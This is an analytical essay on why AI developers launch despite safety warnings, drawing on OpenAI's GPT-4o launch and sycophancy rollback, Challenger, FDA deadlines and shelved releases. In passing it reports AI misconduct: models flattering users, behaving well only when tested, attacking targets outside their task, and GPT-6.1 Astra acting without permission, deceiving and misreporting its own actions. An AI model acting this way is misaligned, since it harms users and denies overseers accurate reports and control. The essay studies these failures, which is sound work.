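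The tenth is only an illustration, since the share of the harm that a real AI developer would bear is unknown. In Commey's model, the developer subtracts its share of the harm from its profits. Commey argues that when liability is weak, the developer leaves the harm from misuse out of its decision because that harm falls on people it does not insure. In a disaster the share could fall well below a tenth, since a company cannot pay out more than it has.

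The developer's cost of delay is also a poor measure of the cost to society. Suppose $150 million of the $200 million is sales that go to competitors. The competitors gain that money, so the cost to society may be closer to $50 million. At that cost, a delay would be worthwhile for society if the flaw was more than 5% likely, but a developer bearing a tenth of the harm would never choose one.

But customers also lose by waiting, and the developer's accounts do not include that loss. If they lose another $150 million, the threshold for society returns to 20%. Some of those customers may be security teams that would have used the model for defence. Commey argues that a company can therefore be too restrictive as well as too quick to release. Controlled access protects the company's subscription income, and the company may ignore the defensive work outsiders would have done with an open model.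 The mismatch between private and public losses does not always favour an early launch, though it probably does when the feared harm is very large and falls on strangers.

### The value of waiting before an irreversible step

The threshold rule compares launching now with a delay that might remove the flaw. The developer may also learn during the delay that it should not launch, and the rule leaves out this benefit.

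*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) developed this idea for decisions about the natural environment. A developer can leave wild land alone and build on it later, but cannot build on it and then restore it after learning that it was worth more untouched. When there is a chance to learn more, waiting is therefore worth more than a comparison of expected gains and losses suggests. The OECD calls this extra worth quasi-option value and says it requires uncertainty, an irreversible step and an opportunity to gain information.

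A release of open weights can meet all three. Suppose the release would earn the developer $100 million, but there is a 10% chance of a flaw that would cause $800 million of harm, all of which the developer would have to pay for. Launching now is worth $20 million on average, so it looks worthwhile. Now suppose a month of testing costs $15 million and reveals for certain whether the flaw exists. The developer has a 90% chance of finding no flaw, launching and earning $100 million, and it cancels if it finds the flaw. Waiting is therefore worth $75 million on average, after the cost of testing. If the developer spent the same month and money but learned nothing, waiting would be worth $5 million, so $70 million of the value comes from learning whether the flaw exists.

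Launching immediately can be the better choice for a hosted model, because the developer can withdraw it. Suppose that if the model is flawed, the developer notices the flaw in use, withdraws the model after a tenth of the harm has occurred and earns nothing. Launching is then worth $82 million on average, slightly more than waiting. This depends on the flaw becoming apparent quickly and on the developer being willing to withdraw a product people have started to rely on. ChatGPT users' protests over GPT-4o suggest that withdrawing such a product is harder than it sounds.

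A developer that bears only a tenth of the harm would launch even if it knew about the flaw, because it would earn $100 million from the release and pay $80 million for the harm. Testing is worth paying for only if some result would change the decision, so this developer has no use for the information.

But waiting does not always teach the developer anything. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which concerns companies deciding whether to adopt AI, distinguishes waiting from running a small trial. Waiting keeps the decision open, while a trial costs some money but shows the company how the technology works in its own business. A limited release can similarly show a developer how real users behave. According to the paper, though, proceeding in steps preserves a choice only if the losses are limited and a real decision remains. OpenAI planned only a few days between the first two stages of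 GPT-6 Astra's rollout, which left little time for the first to affect the second.

### How well the models fit AI

Goel and Okumoto's formula treats faults as separate items that testers find and fix for good. This is doubtful even for ordinary software. Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009), in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*, note that most such models assume independent faults, and that the researcher Ohba disagreed because the parts of a program depend on one another. *A Study on Optimal Release Schedule for Multiversion Software* also rejects the assumptions that programmers fix faults instantly and never introduce new ones. In the first example, if every five fixes created one new fault, getting down to 11 faults would take 55 days instead of 44.

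A language model's problems may not form a list of faults that developers can fix one by one. In UK AISI's tests, Astra attacked targets outside its task much less often when its instructions were stricter. The strength of this tendency depends on how the instructions are worded, and nobody can remove it by correcting a line of code. Further training might weaken it but also strengthen some other unwanted behaviour.

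Early results can also mislead, because a developer that finds few problems in the first weeks could easily conclude that the product is nearly ready. Yamada and Osaki describe a version of the model in which testers first see a failure and then have to trace its cause, so discovery starts slowly and speeds up before it slows again. With the same illustrative numbers, testers would have found 26 faults by day 20 instead of 63, and discovery would be at its fastest. A late penalty of 11.6 a day would still make day 20 the cheapest time to launch, with 74 faults left.

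The formula's biggest weakness for AI safety is that it uses one average cost for every fault. If 99 faults each cost 1 after release and the last costs 901, the average is still 10 and the best release day is unchanged, even though one fault causes most of the damage. That fault may also be unusually hard to find. If testers find it at a rate of only 0.005 a day, it has a 90% chance of remaining on day 20 and an 80% chance on day 44. Those 24 extra days give an r of about 0.11, which raises the threshold for postponing from 2% to about 9% for the $2 billion flaw and the $20 million delay.

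Passing more tests of the same kind gives limited reassurance about rare failures. If a model completes 500 independent runs without failing, the developer can be 95% confident only that its failure rate on such runs is below about 0.6%. At that rate, a million similar requests could produce 6,000 failures. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure.

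Even that assumes the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which UK AISI could not establish for Astra. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, repeating the same test will not find the problem, so r is close to zero however long the delay. A new kind of test might find it in days.

Nobody can reliably put a dollar figure on the worst outcomes either, such as a biological attack. The threshold rule can still help if the developer uses the cost of delay to calculate how large the harm must be to justify postponing. With a $20 million delay, a 1% chance of a flaw and an r of 0.5, postponing is worthwhile if the harm would exceed $4 billion. Experts may well agree on whether a biological attack would exceed that amount, even if they would never agree on an exact figure.

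## Why organisations keep a launch date after warnings

The threshold rule assumes the chance of harm is known. In practice, someone has to estimate it in the last days before a launch, often while colleagues are preparing the event, and someone else has to believe the estimate. The most detailed accounts of this going wrong at an AI developer are about OpenAI in 2024 and 2025. They are old for this field, and many of the details come from anonymous sources.

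### GPT-4o in May 2024

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 was the company's first big chance to apply its new safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the company could release a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower with safeguards in place.

OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before it began testing for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. The tests took about a week. According to a July 2024 Washington Post story, some members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry so that OpenAI could keep to a date its leaders had chosen. *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) put the testing time at nine days and cited a source who said the teams had worked more than 20 hours a day.

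Sources said that OpenAI chose the date because Google was due to present new AI features at its developer conference on 14 May. Safety staff asked Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, for more time. She had delayed some earlier launches at their request, despite objections from the commercial teams, but this time she said the date could not be moved. OpenAI disputes this account and says that only its safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model.

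Neither article mentions an earlier public promise, so the date was probably an internal target while the tests were under way. If OpenAI had launched a week later, it would not have broken any commitment to customers, but Google would have had the attention to itself. An internal target can be as hard to move as a public date if its value depends on a competitor's plans.

A member of OpenAI's preparedness team told the Post that he had agreed with Murati and other leaders in April to launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if the new tests turned up anything alarming. The team rehearsed the tests in the weeks before the launch and booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to study the results.

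With this plan, OpenAI could have kept its date and still acted on a bad result, with much less disruption than cancelling the event. The plan could only work if the results arrived in time, but Kahn and colleagues reported that OpenAI had not entirely finished or verified the safety tests by launch day. The safety team's preliminary view was that the model was safe to release.

The team member said a week had been enough, but admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and that the team did not want to repeat it. A spokesperson said OpenAI had not cut corners, had held back some multimedia features for more safety work, and would allow more time in future. The week was only part of the testing. OpenAI gave more than 100 outside testers access to successive versions of GPT-4o from early March to late June, or from about ten weeks before the launch to about six weeks after it.

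One source told Kahn and colleagues that, after the launch, a safety researcher found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for how well a model can persuade people. Under OpenAI's own rule, a "high" rating would have barred the release. OpenAI replied that a flaw in the later tests had produced the higher ratings and that "medium" was correct. A longer test period might have stopped the launch if the researcher was right, or might have caused a false alarm and a needless delay if OpenAI was right. Outsiders can't tell which was right, but either way OpenAI was still working out what its tests meant after releasing the model.

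Kahn and colleagues describe a similar dispute over o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. A source said many of Murati's teams thought the model was not ready, and that Altman wanted it out quickly to impress investors. OpenAI was then trying to raise up to $7 billion. Two members of the board's safety committee responded that OpenAI had tested the model rigorously and delivered it safely. This account depends heavily on one person, and staff who lose an argument about a launch are more likely to tell a reporter about it than staff who win.

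### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). The newspaper had spoken to eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside (JikGuard, *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months*, 2025). Some testers had less than a week with a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who thought the company should be growing more cautious as its models improved.

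The complaints also concerned what OpenAI tested. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* explains that OpenAI had committed to a demanding test in which specialists train a copy of the model on dangerous material to see how capable a determined misuser could make it. The Financial Times found that OpenAI had done this only with older, weaker models. A former technical employee also criticised the company for testing checkpoints and then developing them further.

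OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models and that automation had made its tests faster. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the newly updated Preparedness Framework.

Automation can shorten testing without any loss of care. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions. Twenty people who each put 10 questions a day to the model and grade the answers would need 50 days, while a program might need an hour. But an automated test can only use questions that somebody has already written. Experts looking for new kinds of problem still need time with the model, and the eight people who complained were testers, so they were in a position to know whether they had enough time.

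The comparison with GPT-4 may also be uneven, because six months was the whole testing period for that model, while the "days" may describe how long some testers had access to one version. GPT-4o's tests for catastrophic risks took a single week, but its outside testing lasted almost four months, so a reporter could truthfully have called its testing very short or quite long.

The record for 2026 is just as uneven. Apollo Research had only three days with GPT-6 Astra, while Anthropic held Mythos back for about four months. Some outside testers evidently still get only days, but there appears to be no public figure for total testing time to show whether the 2023 to 2025 trend has continued.

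### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. It had to withdraw the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please people at the expense of being honest or useful. The model flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive plans. OpenAI describes its decision to launch in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

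Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good. In an A/B test, a small group of users tried the new version while others kept the old one, and those who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the experts who try out each model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process. It weighed the experts' unease against the good test results and launched, which it later called the wrong decision.

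Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a more damaging version in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The update, which employees called HH, was one of several candidates. Users were more likely to come back to it daily, and by then OpenAI's product team was paying close attention to how often people returned. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to flatter and to prolong conversations. Three employees said this team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. According to OpenAI, however, the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and worried more about tone and style.

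A vague warning is much harder to act on than a specific one. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the release and notes that relying on a feeling that a model is strange seems risky. Testers may also have such feelings about models that turn out to be fine. If one update in ten has a serious flaw, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of the flawed updates and 20% of the sound ones, then an update that makes them uneasy has a 25% chance of having a serious flaw. A manager who overruled them would be right three times out of four, and might learn to trust them less.

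A 25% chance that the update was flawed should still have been enough to justify waiting. OpenAI had not announced the update, because it expected users to find the change subtle, so a delay would not have broken a public commitment. If waiting a week had cost $1 million and had a 50% chance of exposing the flaw, it would have been worthwhile for a flaw expected to cause more than $8 million in harm. The update, HH, went to hundreds of millions of people, some of whom used ChatGPT when they were in distress.

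The good results were also weaker evidence than they appeared. People tend to like flattery, so a sycophantic model should do well in a test of whether users like it. OpenAI should have expected a good A/B result whether or not the experts were right, so the result gave it little reason to set their warning aside. The company seems to have gone ahead because it gave measured results more weight than the experts' judgement. It was not under pressure from a promised date.

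OpenAI withdrew the update quickly, changing the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and starting a rollback to the previous version on Monday that took about 24 hours. However, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, called GG, was also too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

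OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception and sycophancy as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the measurements looked good. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI now began adding such tests to its launch process.

### Escalation of commitment

A more personal reason for sticking to a plan is what psychologists call escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a chosen course after evidence that it is failing. Outsiders have difficulty identifying it, because a developer that weighs the consequences without bias may also launch despite a warning. To show bias, researchers must compare people who have the same facts but differ in whether they chose the plan.

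Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, made that comparison with 240 business students. They played an executive dividing research money between two divisions of a company. Half first chose one division to receive $10 million, then learned how it had done in the following years. The other half learned that a predecessor had made this choice. In each half, some students read that the chosen division had done well and others that it had done badly. Everyone then divided $20 million between the two divisions.

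Students who had chosen a division that did badly gave it about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave the previously chosen division between about $8 million and $9.5 million. One of those groups had read the same bad news but had inherited the failing division rather than chosen it. Staw attributed the difference to self-justification, because cutting the money would have meant admitting a mistake, while investing more might still prove the first decision right.

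A more innocent explanation is that the students who chose a division may still have believed in it after one bad result. Something in the description had presumably persuaded them it was the better one, whereas the students who inherited the choice had no such reason to favour it. A manager who named a launch date may similarly have more faith in the model than a newcomer would, without wanting to save face.

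Later attempts to repeat the experiment have had uneven results. The entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy* in FORRT's register of repeated studies lists one failed replication from 2021 and one with mixed results from 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support, using a plan the researchers registered before collecting data.

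The wider literature is more supportive. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon, McNamara and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis of more than three decades of research on what makes people escalate, found support for most of the causes it examined, including personal responsibility for the original decision. It also supported an earlier theory that the causes fall into four groups: features of the project, the psychology of the decision-maker, social pressure and the structure of the organisation. But much of this research uses invented scenarios, in which nobody loses a job or a customer, and combining the studies doesn't remove that weakness.

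Repeated failures can also make people less willing to continue. In one set of drilling decisions, geologists became less willing to pay for another well as the number of dry ones increased, because they treated each dry well as evidence that the site was less likely to hold oil. A safety warning about an AI model is often harder to interpret. The people in charge may tell themselves that the test was faulty, as OpenAI said of the higher persuasion ratings for GPT-4o, and sometimes they will be right.

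Finishing a project late in its life can be sensible too. Suppose a developer has spent $500 million on a model, needs another $10 million to launch it and expects to earn $100 million. The project will lose money overall, but launching would leave the developer $90 million better off than stopping now. Neither the $500 million nor embarrassment about having spent it should affect the decision. An outsider who sees the developer continue cannot tell whether it has reasoned this way or is trying to justify the original spending.

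The experiments support the fairly narrow prediction that an executive who announced an AI launch date and also decides whether to keep it will probably demand stronger evidence for a delay than a colleague with the same information would. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, by Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, tested the idea in a working organisation and found conditional support for giving the later decision to someone who had not made the first. Nobody appears to have run such a test at an AI company. Staw's students were also deciding whether to risk more of their own company's money, whereas a dangerous launch puts other people at risk. Concern for those people might make an executive more willing to admit a mistake, or it might make the mistake harder to face.

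### Challenger and the burden of proof

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets because cold weather had made the joint's rubber seals, called O-rings, too stiff to work reliably.

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had warned of this the evening before. In a teleconference with NASA managers, they pointed out that the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C) on the coldest launch so far, and that an unusual amount of gas had got past the seals on that flight. The forecast for the morning was much colder. Thiokol recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F.

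NASA's managers attacked the reasoning because gas had also got past the seals on a flight at 75°F, so the link with temperature looked doubtful. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April. Thiokol's staff left the call to talk among themselves. A senior executive told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers then withdrew the objection, although the engineers who had raised it had not changed their minds.

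Roger Boisjoly, one of those engineers, later told the presidential commission on the accident that engineers normally had to show that the shuttle was safe to fly, but that night they had to prove beyond doubt that it was not. Lund similarly described pressure to show that the seals would fail.

A reversal of this kind can decide the outcome when the evidence is incomplete. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, used the records of earlier flights to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure of the seals. They put it at 13% or more at 31°F, roughly the temperature at launch. Waiting until it was 60°F would have cut the risk to about 2%.

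| Rule | At 31°F (13% risk) | At 60°F (2% risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Launch unless disaster is more likely than not | Launch | Launch |
| Launch only if the risk is below 5% | Wait | Launch |

The percentages in the rules are only illustrations, but the rules give opposite answers for any risk between 5% and 50%. Waiting for warmer weather would have removed about 85% of the danger, so r in the threshold rule was high. The delay would also have been short.

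The engineers did not have that analysis on the night. They had a few hours to prepare, and the discussion concentrated on flights with seal damage, which seemed to occur in both warm and cool weather. The commission added the undamaged flights and found a much clearer pattern. Only 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had seal damage, compared with all 4 at 63°F or below. The data supporting the warning already existed, and with more time, somebody might have put them together.

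The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the documents and testimony in detail for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that the managers had followed NASA's rules and believed the launch was safe, and that their mistake had developed over several years. She rejected many people's view that the managers knew the danger and gambled to protect the schedule.

Engineers first found heat damage to an O-ring after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. The design did not allow for any damage, so the finding should have been alarming. They studied it, concluded that the joint still had a safety margin, and recommended that flights continue. More damage followed on later flights, and each safe return made it seem more ordinary. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. By January 1986, Thiokol's engineers had helped approve a series of flights with damaged seals, so when they proposed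 a strict temperature limit on the eve of a launch, NASA's managers saw a sudden change of position based on thin evidence.

NASA's behaviour earlier that week fits Vaughan's account better than the idea that its managers were reckless. The agency had already postponed the flight several times, and had called it off the day before because of a faulty hatch handle and strong winds. It would accept a delay for a problem its rules covered. Vaughan argued that the schedule still mattered, because staff had come to see deadlines and limited budgets as a normal part of engineering, so nobody needed to order them to take a risk. If she is right, more conscientious managers would probably not have saved the crew.

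The burden of proof shifted again at NASA before the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. A piece of insulating foam had hit the wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights without causing disaster, and engineers had to show that the damage was dangerous before they could get the pictures they needed to assess it. The official investigation drew heavily on Vaughan's work.

These two cases can show how a reasonable organisation comes to ignore good advice, but not how often this happens. Investigators examined both because people died. Managers probably overruled warnings on other occasions when nothing went wrong, or accepted warnings that turned out to be mistaken, and few people wrote about it.

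Several features of AI development could make normalisation easier. A rocket failure is obvious within minutes, but a developer may not see the harm a model does. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress at the time of the April 2025 update. A company that does not look for a problem can easily treat the lack of reports as good news. A developer may also compare each new model with the last one rather than with a fixed standard, as in April 2025, when GG seemed acceptable partly because HH was worse.

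The shrinking test periods could be another example. After GPT-4o, OpenAI's staff said they did not want to repeat the rush, but a year later other testers complained that they had only days to test. Safe launches after short tests may have made short tests seem normal. But better automation would have produced the same trend, and the public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

Past safe launches are weaker evidence about the next launch for AI models than they were for the shuttle. Every shuttle flight used much the same joint, so a safe return gave at least some evidence about the next flight, but a new AI model can have abilities that its predecessor lacked. A developer therefore has less excuse for relying on a run of safe launches.

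Warnings sometimes work. In September 2026, OpenAI's researchers persuaded the company to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Thiokol also had the power to stop the Challenger launch, because a senior NASA manager had said he would not launch against the company's advice. But formal authority to stop a launch is of little use if the people who hold it feel they must first prove that disaster is likely.

### Deadlines and drug safety

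To find out whether decisions made under a deadline are worse on average, researchers need to compare many similar decisions, some made close to a deadline and some not. Case studies don't allow that comparison. The closest example comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. Since a 1992 law, drug companies have paid the agency fees, and in return it has worked to target dates for its reviews.

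In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that the FDA's approvals of drugs with new active ingredients bunched up in the weeks before its review deadlines. They then compared the drugs it approved in the last two months before a deadline with those it approved at other times.

| What happened later | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
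| The drug left the market for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| The drug received a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| The maker stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that timing made no difference. If 2% of the drugs approved at other times were withdrawn for safety reasons, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 10% of those approved just before a deadline were withdrawn. The interval runs from 1.3 to 27.8, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 3% to 36%. Safety withdrawals are rare, so a handful of drugs had a large effect on the result.

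The FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that an FDA official objected that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, the drugs approved at other times are a small and possibly unusual comparison group. Janet Woodcock, who was in charge of drugs at the FDA, said in CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* that the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse.

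The researchers at first stood by their figures. Carpenter later accepted that the FDA had found real mistakes in the data, but said the agency's own records also contained errors. According to the corrected figures in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the FDA approved 88 drugs close to a deadline between 1993 and 2005, and 15% of them later had a severe safety problem. Carpenter maintained that these drugs were still more likely to have such problems than other drugs.

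Fifteen per cent of 88 is about 13 drugs. If four of those belonged in the other group, the rate would fall to about 11%, so a dispute over a few approval dates matters a good deal. The researchers later corrected the data behind the original odds ratios, so those ratios are best left aside. The corrected study still suggests a link, but less certainly than the first headlines implied.

Even if drugs approved just before a deadline do have more safety problems, the deadline may not be the cause. The FDA can approve an easy drug early, while a difficult one is more likely to take all the available time, and difficult drugs might have more safety problems with or without a deadline. Comparing drugs approved just before a deadline with those approved soon after would help, because reviewers presumably found many of the later ones difficult too. If the later ones turned out to be safer, the extra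 time would be a more likely explanation. Carpenter regarded the deadlines as a stand-in for the broader pressure on the FDA to approve drugs.

A launch date probably puts more pressure on an AI developer than a review deadline puts on the FDA. The FDA can meet its deadline by refusing a drug, but a developer has to launch something to meet its date, unless it has a fallback such as the older version of GPT-4o. A developer also judges its own product, which earns nothing until release, whereas the FDA judges products made by others. However, a developer can keep improving a hosted model after launch and can withdraw it within a day or so, which makes a rushed decision less harmful if somebody notices the problem.

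No comparable study of AI launches appears to exist, and one would be hard to do well. Suppose 7.5% of unhurried launches led to a serious safety problem and rushing doubled the figure to 15%. Researchers would need about 280 launches of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so they would have to count minor updates as well as major models. Somebody would have to decide what counts as a serious problem without knowing which launches had been rushed. Researchers would also need to know when each developer settled on its launch date and when testers received the final version, and developers rarely publish either.

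## Releases that were postponed, cancelled or held back

There is no statistical study of late changes to release plans, so the best evidence is a handful of delays that developers have acknowledged. Some involved new models, and others involved new features for existing products. The feature cases are weaker evidence about how hard it is to stop a model release, because a developer that drops a feature can still sell the rest of the product.

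### ChatGPT's voice mode

OpenAI demonstrated a new voice feature for ChatGPT when it launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. People could talk to the model and interrupt it much as they would a person. The text and image functions were available straight away, and OpenAI said paying users would start to get the voice feature "in the coming weeks".

On 25 June OpenAI wrote on X that it had planned to begin a small trial in late June but needed another month. It wanted to make the model better at recognising and refusing certain content, improve the user experience, and prepare its servers for millions of live conversations. The trial began on 30 July, and OpenAI started opening the feature to all Plus subscribers in late September. Video and screen sharing, which OpenAI had also shown in May, did not arrive until December.

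When the trial began, OpenAI said it had restricted the model to four preset voices and built a system to block any others, which made it harder to imitate a real person. It is unclear how much of this work OpenAI did in the extra month. Safety was only one of its reasons, and the shortage of server capacity might have caused the delay by itself.

OpenAI seems to have first disclosed the late June target when it announced that it would miss it. Until then, it had told customers only to expect the release in "the coming weeks", and the wait turned out to be 11 weeks. Some were disappointed, but few could have made firm plans around such a vague promise.

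### Microsoft's Recall

On 20 May 2024, Microsoft announced that Recall would arrive on 18 June with a new range of laptops called Copilot+ PCs. Recall is a Windows feature that regularly takes screenshots so that users can search for things they saw earlier. Security researchers got an early version working and found that it stored its record of the user's activity in a database that malicious software could easily read.

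On 7 June, Microsoft said it would encrypt the database and leave Recall off unless the user turned it on. It still planned to launch on 18 June. On 13 June, it said that volunteers who test early versions of Windows would get the feature first instead. Microsoft then postponed this test twice, and the volunteers received Recall on 22 November. Recall became generally available on 25 April 2025, about ten months after the original date.

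The announcement helped expose the problem because it gave outside researchers a reason to examine Recall and four weeks to do so. If Microsoft had launched without warning, researchers would probably have found the same flaw after people had started using the feature. Announcing a release date can therefore produce safety evidence, but it can also make that evidence harder to act on.

Microsoft also had unusually strong reasons to listen. In April a US government review blamed the company's poor security for a serious breach of officials' email. In early May its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to put security ahead of new features. On 13 June, the day Microsoft postponed Recall, the company's president answered questions in Congress about its security record.

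The laptops went on sale on 18 June as planned, with every feature except Recall. This was far less disruptive than postponing them would have been, because manufacturers and shops could keep to their schedules.

### OpenAI's open-weight model

On 31 March 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight language model, its first since GPT-2 in 2019, in the coming months. On 10 June he told people to expect it later in the summer, but not in June. He said the research team had done something unexpected and impressive that needed more time, and did not mention safety.

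A month later he postponed the model again. On Friday 11 July he wrote that OpenAI had intended to release it the following week but needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He did not know how long this would take, and added that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI released two versions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned.

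Alongside the models, OpenAI published a study in which its researchers trained a copy of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The copy stayed below the "High" level in OpenAI's safety framework. The Financial Times had reported in April that OpenAI had run this kind of test only on older, weaker models. OpenAI may have started the work before July, so it is hard to know what the extra three weeks added.

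This is the clearest case of a developer publicly postponing a model for safety testing. OpenAI still released the model within the public window at the time, which was "later this summer", on 5 August. It had missed an internal target for a particular week, although reporters already expected the model around then and Altman confirmed the timing when he announced the delay.

### ChatGPT's adult mode

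OpenAI postponed allowing erotica in ChatGPT. In October 2025, Altman said it would be available to verified adults from December, but users did not get it that month. Republic World's *What Is ChatGPT’s ‘Erotic Mode’* describes December as the start of a broader change in OpenAI's rules, and says executives gave the first quarter of 2026 for a separate adult mode after Altman's statement. However, Altman had specifically mentioned erotica when he gave the December date.

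The feature also missed its new window. In March 2026 there were reports that OpenAI had delayed it to work on higher priorities. On 26 March, five days before the quarter ended, Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had put it on hold indefinitely. The company wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding what to do. Staff were worried about unhealthy attachment and about children seeing sexual material, while investors thought the feature was too risky for the little money it would bring in.

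There was a technical problem too. OpenAI had trained its earlier models to avoid sexual conversations, and it found this hard to change.

Other reports emphasise business reasons. According to Thubron, in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*, OpenAI attributed the hold to a shift towards other products, the same reason it gave for closing its video app, Sora. OpenAI's former vice-president of product policy had opposed the feature, but it is unclear how much this affected the decision. Safety concerns and commercial doubts both favoured delay, and either might have been enough to cause it.

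Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported on 6 September that ChatGPT's adult content option still had no launch date, more than eight months after it was originally due. OpenAI has not ruled the feature out, so this is an indefinite postponement, though it looks much like a cancellation to anyone waiting for it. The delay was easy for OpenAI because ChatGPT kept its existing restrictions and nobody lost anything they had been using.

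### Anthropic's Mythos-class models

Anthropic held back its Mythos-class models for about four months without having promised a public date. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) describes the account Amodei posted on X on 21 October 2026. Anthropic first had the models in February. Only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them until June, when Anthropic made them generally available with stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei wrote that the company had probably given up much of a several-month lead.

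Anthropic ended the wait in June by releasing Claude Fable 5 with safeguards. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* explains that Anthropic thought Mythos 5, the same model without them, posed too great a hacking risk for public release. If users could easily get round the safeguards, Fable might be a national security risk as well, according to the newsletter.

Amodei wrote the post to defend Anthropic against criticism from Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group. He listed nine decisions that he said had cost the company money but made AI safer. He so had good reason to stress safety over Anthropic's other concern, the expense of running Mythos. Giving the model to a few partners first is consistent with both motives, because it limits misuse and needs few chips.

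Constantin reports that by October, Anthropic considered GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly as good as Mythos at exploiting security flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos, so its partners had some time to fix their systems before a close substitute appeared. Amodei's account, as Constantin relays it, includes no figures to show whether they fixed enough of them to prevent serious attacks.

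### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026, the day before its developer conference, DevDay. It had planned to release the model in October, but that date was an internal target. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, thought the company might have announced the model at DevDay. If so, OpenAI shelved the model about a day before it would have publicly committed to a release.

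Saachi Jain of OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that the new model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas, alignment and scope. According to the passage quoted in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* (Reece, 2026), it did poorly on alignment tests, which measured how well it followed people's wishes. On scope, it would continue with a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, and in some tests, according to Rai, it gave an inaccurate account of what it had done.

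These problems were especially awkward because OpenAI had just advertised the previous model as good at staying within its scope. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, it described a new test based on a recent incident in which its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test measured whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In UK AISI's simulations, however, GPT-6 Astra did attack outside targets.

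In April 2025, an overly flattering version of GPT-4o had seemed acceptable partly because it was compared with a worse version. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra probably made GPT-6.1 Astra seem less acceptable. Customers who already had a model that was better at staying within its instructions would have had little reason to accept one that was worse at it. Without published failure rates for GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders can't tell how much worse it was, or whether OpenAI would have released the same model a year earlier.

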